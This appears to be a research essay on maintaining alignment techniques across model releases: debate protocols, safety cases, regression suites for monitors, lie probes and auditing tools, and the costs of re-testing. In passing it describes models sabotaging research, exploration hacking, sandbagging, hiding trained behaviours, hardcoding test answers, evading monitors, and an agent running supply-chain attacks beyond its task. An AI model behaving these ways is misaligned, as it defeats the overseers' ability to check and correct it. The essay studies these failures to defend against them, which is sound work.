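*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. In its protocol, the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person could check a few sentences of a legal contract instead of reading all of it. The result depends on competition between the debaters, because several theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation depends on human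 judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-prover alternatives.

The drawback is that the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### What the prover-estimator protocol changed

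*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a complete argument by giving Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim on which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges the last one. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

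Suppose Alice splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess which one was false, and had a one in five chance of being right. Now he gives each subclaim a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, the error will be about 4 points in the next round and less than 1 in the round after. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

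The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can keep her average score low, even if her argument is unstable.

Stability means that small errors cannot easily overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

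whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For example, Alice might claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one bad study would overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof with 50 essential steps is just as delicate. When the only available argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

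*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks one of its subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If her claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, he would catch her in at least one debate in 1,024 on average, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. By comparison, if every claim had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take more than nine billion judgements. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box.

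For someone who wants to store a method, the most important difference between the two protocols is whether Bob can use the same procedure against every Alice. The 2025 theorem guarantees a suitable Bob for each Alice, but he may have to be different each time, so a Bob trained against one model's Alice is not guaranteed to work against the next model's. The 2026 theorem gives Bob a single procedure that works against every Alice. That procedure would not go out of date just because a new model argues differently, although the human judgements it relies on could still become less reliable.

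Proofs can also contain mistakes. According to the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional instead of marginal probabilities. Anyone who had stockpiled the earlier version would have had a faulty guarantee. Checking proofs by computer, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did for a central theorem in 2023, removes most of this risk, but it doesn't show whether real debaters meet the assumptions.

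### What would have to hold for each new model

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The table combines their main assumptions with those of the theorems. Most of the checks are suggestions, not established procedures.

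| Assumption | How to check it on a new model |
|---|---|
| The debater can answer its own subclaims | Ask it similar questions with known answers |
| Its arguments are stable | Calculate ρ from how the subclaims combine |
| Judges are right about the final subclaim | Have experts judge a sample again |
| Training finds the winning strategies | No reliable method yet |
| A few errors would do little damage | Review what the model can do in its role |

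Stability is the only one of these assumptions that can be calculated. The others need evidence about a particular model, its judges or its use, and that evidence can go out of date like any other test result.

The assumption about training is the hardest to check. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and strongly expect that doing so will require new tools for looking inside models. If those tools resemble today's probes, developers will have to refit and retest them for each model, so the theoretical guarantee will depend on the kind of technique it was supposed to improve on.

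Training may also fail to find a good strategy even when the model isn't avoiding one. The 2025 proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by giving a procedure for constructing him, but nobody can run the procedure because each step requires the true answers. Developers would have to train Bob by ordinary methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, and suggest getting his probabilities from repeated samples or from the model's token probabilities. Developers would have to settle such details by experiment, and the best choices might differ between models.

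Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct learning problems in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find that debate can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels lead to not many more than k mistakes. In some debate problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause on the order of a thousand mistakes. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real questions resemble them.

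Buhl and colleagues report that, in experiments with real debaters, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when judges and debaters had much the same information. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. Their plan requires training to continue throughout deployment, so a developer could not apply debate just once after a scare.

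Somebody would also have to keep the argument up to date, because a list of assumptions is of little use if nobody rechecks it when the model changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for treating them mainly as justifications written after development. Engineers in established safety-critical industries instead use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

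### Unfinished methods and failed assumptions

Shah and colleagues considered approaches with more general theoretical guarantees but doubted that they would be ready in time. They accepted more ad hoc methods with "rough edges" because developers can use them sooner. Jonah Brown-Cohen is an author of both that plan and all the debate protocols from 2023 onwards described above, so this is not a dispute between rival camps. Still, theory can contribute only so much to a stockpile today, because an unfinished method can't help after a scare, however long it would have stayed valid.

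Mathematical assumptions can fail too. Many results in computer science relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The refutation does not affect the prover-estimator theorems, which do not use the hypothesis because they compare the debaters' computing power only with each other's.

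The episode still shows a practical advantage of writing assumptions down. When an assumption fails, the owner of a stockpile can look up every method that depends on it. Nobody can do that for assumptions that the inventors of a tuned method never noticed.

### Tuned methods that theory later explained

Many techniques fall between theory and trial and error, because people found them by experiment and others later explained why they work. Researchers used linear probes before anyone proved the theorem about linear readouts, and chain-of-thought monitoring worked in practice before anyone defined opaque serial depth. The owner of a technique still needs to test it, but can use the explanation to decide when, for example after a change to the output stage or a large increase in depth.

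An explanation can also lead developers to watch for the wrong change. A developer who retested monitors only when serial depth rose sharply might have missed the decline in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI attributes to greater capability. Techniques that have an explanation therefore still need some tests on a fixed schedule.

Developers can also put a method into practice without its theoretical guarantees carrying over. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This training resembles debate, but proofs in which every step is essential are highly unstable, so the stability theorems do little to explain why it works. Its success is better evidence that developers can train models to criticise each other than that the debate guarantees hold in practice.

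### How far the evidence allows a comparison

Few theory-based methods have a record across several generations of models, so nobody can fairly compare their survival rates with those of tuned methods. Tuned methods have some history, including the training methods Anthropic has reused since Claude Opus 4.5 and the monitors that became less effective on Astra. The lack of similar failures for debate is weak evidence in its favour, because developers have had few chances to observe any.

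The answer also depends on whether someone stores a theorem or a training recipe. A correct theorem remains true as models change, so it should outlast a result that rests only on tests of old models. But a new model may not meet the theorem's assumptions, and for debate, checking them would mostly take experiments. No one has shown that a debate recipe, with its prompts, training schedule and human judges, stays valid longer than a recipe tuned by experiment.

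Researchers could collect the missing evidence without waiting for better theorems by running the same debate protocol on successive models. They could record how often each model can answer its own subclaims, how stable its arguments are, and how often the judges are wrong. If those figures stayed steady as the models became more capable, the case for keeping debate in reserve would be much stronger.

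## What should a regression suite for alignment techniques contain?

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun on every new version of a program to check that what worked before still works. AI companies already run such tests on their models. Nobody appears to have built a suite for unused alignment techniques, but most of the parts exist.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

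The best starting point is the suite that OpenAI uses to track how easily people can monitor its models' reasoning. It contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI divides into three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use tasks with only a few routes to the solution, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
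- Outcome-property tests use something that researchers can measure reliably in the output, such as whether a programming agent cheated. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning.

Each kind of test gets its right answers from a different source, so each can fail differently. An intervention test stops working when the intervention no longer affects the model, as happened with sandbagging. A process test will unfairly penalise a monitor if a more inventive model finds a route that the experts missed. Outcome-property tests depend on a grader. One such test checks whether an agent gets the user's consent before acting. When OpenAI reviewed the cases that the monitor had missed in Astra's longer chains of thought, most were disagreements with the grader, for instance about which file operation needed consent.

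In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets, along with code for computing the score. They left out the tests that use private or restricted data and released a few others only in part. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, applies six of the suite's evaluations to 12 models and finds that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depends on the evaluation and on what the model has to control. It would therefore be risky to store controllability tests as a substitute for monitorability tests.

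The release also includes software that shows how to run the tests, using made-up model outputs. OpenAI says it will not support this software, so anyone who wants to run the suite in two years will have to maintain their own version. OpenAI also warns that safety scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the datasets, graders and policies keep changing. It has added results from the new scoring method to its older system cards, and the owner of a stockpile should copy this approach.

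### Tests of models and tests of techniques

OpenAI also ran ordinary regression tests before it released Astra. It tried jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing on Astra and its safeguards together, and found no material regressions. When it searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. Replaying old prompts could not have revealed the new jailbreaks, just as it could not reveal Gemma 3's weaknesses.

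Petri is a more general tool. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the tested model might misbehave, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise. An add-on to the third version can use the system prompt and surrounding software of a real deployment. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose other tools include Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). A shared framework should also help a stockpile, because a test is less likely to become unusable when its inventor moves on to other work.

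The jailbreak tests and Petri test models. A good result doesn't show that any particular technique works, and a technique for catching misbehaviour can't be tested without some misbehaviour to catch. Inspect can run tests of models or techniques. The monitorability suite scores a model and a monitor together, so what it tests depends on which of the two changes. OpenAI compared several monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, which tested techniques, and used one monitor to compare Astra with Sol, which tested models.

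Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a suite specifically for testing techniques. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour in each run. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text.

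How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example chats. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. On the easiest of the four combinations, tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who had tested only on the easy models would have kept several tools in reserve that reduce the success rate on harder ones.

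An investigator can also fail to understand good evidence from an auditing tool. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent investigating the model asked generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. An auditing tool therefore needs a new test when the investigator changes, even if the audited model stays the same.

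### A record of assumptions for each technique

A suite for stockpiled techniques could begin with a record of what each technique assumes and a quick check for each assumption. An entry for the lie-detecting probe might look like this:

| Assumption | Cheap check on a new model | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The software reads activations correctly | Compare the model's outputs with and without the software attached | Repair the software before any other test |
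| The model accepts prewritten text as its own words | Run ten of the stored statements | Collect lies that the model produces itself |
| The output stage reads activations linearly | Look at the published design | Add a nonlinear probe to the tests |
| Lies leave a trace that the probe can find | Refit on 100 lies and 100 honest replies, then again with the labels shuffled | Run the full test before relying on the probe |
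| Replies are about as long as those in the original test | Measure the length of current replies | Add longer replies to the test |

In the fourth row, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new replies. If the real probe also does no better than chance, the recipe has probably failed.

Other techniques can also be checked with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate written reasoning for legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and has full coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Emmons and colleagues checked the ratings by degrading some of the reasoning. Falling coverage scores might have given an early warning about Astra, whose shorter chains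 of thought often leave out evidence that a monitor needs. But the method measures only how a model reasons by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it cannot replace tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

These checks are mainly useful for finding failures early and deciding which techniques to test first. Passing all of them doesn't show that a technique works.

### Fixed tests and fresh ones

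The main tests should include a fixed set, so that results can be compared across models, and a fresh set written for each release by the same procedure. OpenAI made a fresh set for ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently because of contamination concerns. Fresh sets tend to be small because they take work to make. With 20 cases and a score near 90%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so such a set can reveal only a large drop.

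Published datasets can supply part of the fixed set. The one released with *Telling FIBS* covers several types of deception, in settings from curated conversations to agents on long tasks. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, has released labelled transcripts of agents misbehaving, in some cases because they were prompted to. It warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that a monitor's good score on them is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

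Even a well-made test becomes less informative if people keep using it to make decisions. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* warns that a developer who retrains a model each time a test finds a problem may eventually select a model that is misaligned in a way the tests miss. The essay suggests that a developer with many good, largely independent tests could perhaps repeat this loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

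The owner of a technique can overfit it to the suite by adjusting the recipe until it passes. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 models to develop their tools. A stockpile's maintainers could also reserve some models for development, and leave them out of the final score.

### Controls and side effects

Model organisms can serve as positive controls, since a working technique should find their known flaws. Clean models can serve as negative controls, since a technique that flags one is wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which investigators rated how confident they were that each model was deliberately underperforming. They had to be at least 90% confident for every model that was and at most 50% confident for every benign one. They also had to give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

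The clean models should go through a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise a technique could pass by detecting the fine-tuning rather than the flaw.

Model organisms can be poor controls for lie detectors, because training a model to say something false may also make the model believe it. A detector would then be right not to flag the statement. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which many organisms could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on organisms whose beliefs the researchers had verified, so those organisms are a better choice for a regression suite.

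The suite's honest replies should include fiction and role-play as well as plain factual answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that one common kind of deception probe often flags innocent fiction and role-play. If the honest replies are all plain factual answers, such a probe will look much more precise in the suite than it would in ordinary use.

A suite should also measure how a technique affects a model's normal work. The Astra system card reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested the model with its biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. The owner of a stockpiled training method would need both kinds of figure, plus ordinary capability scores with and without the method. A probe doesn't change the model's answers, so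 its side effects are mainly false alarms and delays.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that the probe caught 90% of the old model's lies, and its owner wants to know whether recall has fallen to 80% on the new one. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of lies needed from each model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when there is none, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The answer is

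n = 2.80² × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196.

Checking the probe's false alarm rate takes more cases because false alarms are rare. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 honest replies per model, though these are much easier to collect than lies.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 196 lies come from 14 scenarios with 14 lies each, and that the probe's results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The lies then carry only as much information as

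196 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.2) ≈ 54

independent ones, and the power drops from 80% to about 31%. Writing more scenarios would help far more than collecting more lies from each.

Testing many techniques produces false alarms. If a stockpile contains thirty techniques and none has changed, tests at the 5% level will still show an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 changes per release, half of them apparent improvements. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at each release is 79%. Discarding every technique that appears to have declined would therefore gradually empty the stockpile, even if none had become less effective.

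One solution is to demand stronger evidence from every test. Dividing the 5% by thirty would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each technique would then need about 397 lies per model for the same power. It takes fewer cases to test in two stages:

1. Test every technique on 196 cases per model.
2. If the result has changed significantly, repeat the test on 392 new cases per model.
3. Record a change only if the second test also finds a significant one in the same direction.

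With this rule, the owner would record a false change about once in 27 releases. The two stages together would still detect a real fall from 90% to 80% about 78% of the time. Once the second test confirms a fall, the owner can use the checks described earlier to find out whether the technique or the test is at fault.

The suite should compare each new model with the one on which the technique was first validated, as well as with the previous model. If recall falls from 90% to 87%, then 84%, then 81%, a test with 196 cases has at most about a 15% chance of detecting each drop. Comparing the last model with the first is much more likely to reveal the decline.

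### What open-weight models can stand in for

Outsiders can run such a suite on models whose weights anyone can download. They usually can't refit a probe or train a model organism with the leading closed models, and sometimes they can't even read those models' reasoning. For example, Apollo Research had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

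Open models are good enough for finding many kinds of failure. A researcher who didn't invent a technique can try to follow its recipe on an open model to check whether the instructions are complete and the software still runs. Open models can also be made into model organisms with known flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues released a second set of these built on Qwen 3 14B, so the owner of an auditing tool can quickly test the tool on another model family.

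The record of assumptions can help with choosing the models. If a probe might depend on how information moves through the layers, the suite should include models with less common designs, such as Ouro and GPT-OSS. Testing five ordinary transformers of similar size would reveal less about what might break the probe. If a recipe fails on most of the open models, it probably isn't worth using scarce testing time to try it on a closed one.

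A pass on open models is weaker evidence. It supports the recipe for training a probe but not any finished probe, and even OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each of its models. Open models may also lack the abilities that cause a technique to fail, such as Astra's ability to do more without written reasoning.

The flaws in model organisms may be unrealistically easy to find, too. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they added each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. Problems that develop during months of ordinary training might be more diffuse. The study's main results also come from a single base model.

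Developers could make the open-model results more useful by running the same suite on their closed models and publishing the difference in results. Suppose a refitted probe catches 92% of lies on an open model and 85% on a closed one. Outsiders who later improve the probe on the open model would have a rough idea of how much to discount their results. The gap of 7 percentage points could change in the next generation, so the developer would have to measure it again at each major release.

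## What does re-testing cost at each release, and when is rebuilding cheaper?

Re-testing a technique probably costs a few thousand dollars in computing if the test needs only ordinary queries to the model. Staff time, access and retraining can each cost far more. The owner of a stockpile therefore has to decide which techniques to keep testing and which to store and repair only on request.

### What the tester needs from the model

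| The re-test needs | Typical techniques | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Monitors that read text, audits by conversation | Usage fees and the time to read results |
| Activations | Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders | Permission, if the model is closed |
| Retraining | Training methods, tests that use model organisms | Computing time |

Refitting a probe takes little computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April review of evaluation costs, prices an hour on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, at $2.50. If running a few thousand replies through a large open model kept eight of these chips busy for three hours, the bill would be $60. An outsider can't refit a probe on a closed model without the developer's consent.

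Retraining is much more expensive. The review puts three benchmarks that involve training models or running research code at about $2,400, $5,500 and $9,500 per evaluation, but the models in them are small. Testing an alignment training method on a leading model means training the model with and without the method. The two versions may be able to share the first 99% of base training, as in *Alignment Pretraining*. The review puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so running the last 1% a second time would cost $0.5 million to $1 million, plus the cost of repeating the post-training. Few training methods could be tested this way at every release, so most re-tests of these methods will have to use smaller or open models.

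### What the runs cost

The best public cost figures for testing AI agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under standard conditions. Its 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

Costs vary widely around that average. On one programming benchmark with 50 tasks, a full evaluation cost between $4 and $1,600, or 8 cents to $32 per task. A single evaluation of a leading model on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, cost as much as $2,829. Cost also depends on the software around the model, and another project found that agent set-ups differed in cost by a factor of 33 on identical tasks. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On a set of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. An owner could save a lot by switching to cheaper agent software, but would then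 have to rerun the old model with it, because the agent's ability to evade a monitor might also have changed.

Shortening tests saves far more for static tests, which ask fixed questions and score the answers, than for agent tests. Researchers have cut the computing for static tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. One team reduced a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For agent tests, the best published saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from keeping only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. The review identifies no general method for shortening tests that involve training.

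These savings are better suited to ranking models on a leaderboard than to checking whether a stockpiled technique, such as a monitor, still meets its pass mark. Dropping the tasks that agents nearly always fail could also remove the rare cases of successful sabotage that a monitor is meant to catch.

Running everything on the leaderboard eight times, however, would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The repeats can change the conclusion. In one well-known customer-service test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight. Consistency matters even more for a safeguard, because a model that can try eight times may need the monitor to fail only once.

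Nobody appears to have published the price of an alignment audit, but *AuditBench* allows a rough estimate for the agent's part. Its investigator examined each of 56 models 16 times with each tool, so re-testing one tool takes 896 runs, or about $1,650 at the leaderboard's average cost per run. Testing the tool on a new base model would also require training the 56 models again, which this estimate excludes.

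New test material can also cost more than running the test. An evaluation company told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI avoided this expense in its fresh set for ExploitBench by using flaws that were already public.

### An illustrative yearly budget

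Suppose a stockpile holds thirty techniques and each re-test takes 2,000 agent runs, for instance 250 scenarios with eight runs each. At $1.84 a run, re-testing one technique costs about $3,700.

Ten releases a year is a realistic pace for a single company. OpenAI dated the system card for GPT-6 Astra September 3, 2026. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on October 7 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, gaps of 34 and 41 days. Testing all thirty techniques at each of ten releases would cost about $1.1 million a year, excluding labour and retraining.

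The price per run is the least reliable number in this calculation. At $32, the top of the range for the programming benchmark, the yearly bill would be $19.2 million. The leaderboard's average also includes cheaper models, while stockpiled techniques have to be tested on the newest ones.

Sharing runs between techniques would lower the bill. Monitors and probes that only read what a model does can all be scored on the same runs, if someone has saved the text and activations. If half of the thirty techniques could share one set of runs, the owner would need 16 sets per release instead of 30, and the yearly cost would fall to about $590,000. The review recommends similar sharing between organisations. Developers, academics and auditors often pay for overlapping evaluations and publish only a final score, which nobody else can reuse.

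The cost of staff time could easily exceed these sums. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment, such as a tool or website that did not work. On another benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Someone has to read the records to find such cases. If 800 of the 2,000 runs contain errors and each takes five minutes to check, re-testing one technique once takes 67 hours of reading. Re-testing thirty techniques at ten releases a year would take 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about ten people.

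### Time and access

Outside testers are often limited more by time and access to the model than by money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

Such limits would rule out most of the re-testing budgeted above. Suppose a shared connection allows 20 runs at a time and each run takes an hour. Re-testing one technique would then take 100 hours, or just over four days. Re-testing all thirty would take 125 days, by which time OpenAI would have released about three more models at its recent pace. With five days of access, the owner could re-test only one technique.

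A tester with little time can concentrate on the cases most likely to be informative. UK AISI tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model carried out full attacks on simulated software projects outside its task in 29.2% of runs. AISI then stated the limits of the task more plainly and tried the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

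At $1.84 a run, those 99 runs would have cost $182. The drop is far too large to be chance alone. This method can find large effects, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often a technique fails in general, because the scenarios are unusual by design. If the tester also picked them for their high scores in an earlier round, some of the drop would have happened anyway.

Even AISI published its results late, on September 28, which was 25 days after the date on OpenAI's system card for Astra and nine days before the next card. An owner who waits for published results before deciding what to re-test may always be about one release behind.

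Outside testers have little leverage to ask for more time, because companies grant them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' good side, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Re-testing a stockpiled technique is presumably a low priority, since a developer deciding whether to release a model has more urgent questions than whether an unused probe still works.

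Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm then or during internal use. Developers have started to run some tests earlier. OpenAI required Astra to pass "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Tests of unused techniques don't need to block anything, so a developer could run them after that check, while staff are using the model, and have weeks rather than days to finish.

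Testing once, on a nearly finished model, is more realistic than testing at many points during training, which would be hard to afford. Pythia, a family of small research models, includes 154 versions of each model saved during training. Researchers who later studied the cost of evaluation observed that testing every saved version can cost more than pretraining.

### How often to test

How often to re-test depends on how fast models change, and they are changing faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. If re-testing once a year was enough in the earlier period, the equivalent interval now is about six months, or between four and nine months given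 the uncertainty.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the speed-up is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A developer that wants to use a stockpiled technique on its internal models may therefore need a faster schedule than the public record suggests.

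METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, suggests similar urgency. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 27% between releases spaced like OpenAI's, and nearly sevenfold over eight releases.

Time horizons are an imperfect guide to when to re-test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed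 by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An owner could reasonably use the trend to decide how often to re-test, but shouldn't treat any particular horizon as the point at which a monitor fails.

Suppose instead that each release leaves a technique working with probability 0.9. The chance that it survives eight releases, about ten months at OpenAI's recent pace, is

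0.9⁸ = 0.43.

Nobody has measured this survival rate for stockpiled techniques, and the answer depends heavily on it. The chance is 66% at a rate of 0.95 and 17% at 0.8. Duan's results suggest that 0.9 is too high for a frozen probe, since fine-tuning alone substantially reduced accuracy in about half of cases. For a recipe that the owner refits each time, 0.9 may be too low.

The table shows what less frequent testing would save for the thirty techniques in the example. It assumes that the tests are always accurate, that the owner repairs every failed technique after each test, and that an emergency is equally likely after any release.

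| Full test after every | Yearly cost of runs | Chance that a technique has failed since its last test |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $1.1 million | 0% |
| 2 releases | $552,000 | 5% |
| 5 releases | $221,000 | 18% |
| 10 releases | $110,000 | 35% |

Testing after every second release looks like good value here, because it halves the cost and lowers confidence only slightly. Quick checks could be even better value. If a 100-run check of every technique at every release led to a full test 15% of the time, the checks would cost $55,000 a year and the full tests $166,000. That is about as much as testing everything twice a year, but the owner would learn of most failures within one release. The quick checks would have to be sensitive enough, which the owner would need to confirm by sometimes running the full test on techniques that pass.

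Some techniques are presumably much sturdier than others, which affects how often each should be tested. Suppose half survive each release with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81, so the average for the first release is still 0.9. After eight releases, 55% would still work, compared with 43% if every technique had a 0.9 chance each time. A technique that had passed all eight tests would have an 83% chance of being in the sturdier half, so its owner could test it less often and spend the money on newer techniques.

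The number of releases is also a crude measure of change. If a company splits one large update into two small ones, the number of releases doubles, but the risk to a technique may stay the same. A single release can bring a very large change, as Astra did. A large fall in perplexity or a new architecture is therefore a better reason for a full test than a new version number.

### Maintaining, storing or rebuilding

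Suppose that keeping one technique ready costs $190,000 a year. About $37,000 pays for ten re-tests and the other $153,000 pays for staff to read results and make repairs. If the chance that a developer needs the technique in a given year is 10%, the upkeep per expected use is

$190,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1.9 million.

On these terms, maintenance is worthwhile if

U < q × (R + mV),

where U is the yearly upkeep, q the yearly chance of need, R the cost of rebuilding, m the number of months saved by having the technique ready, and V the value of each month. If rebuilding would cost $400,000 and take six months, a month has to be worth more than $250,000. For a company that has withdrawn a major product after an accident, it probably is. If the company keeps running the dangerous model in the meantime, the value of a month also includes the harm that the technique would have prevented, which is harder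 to price but could be far larger.

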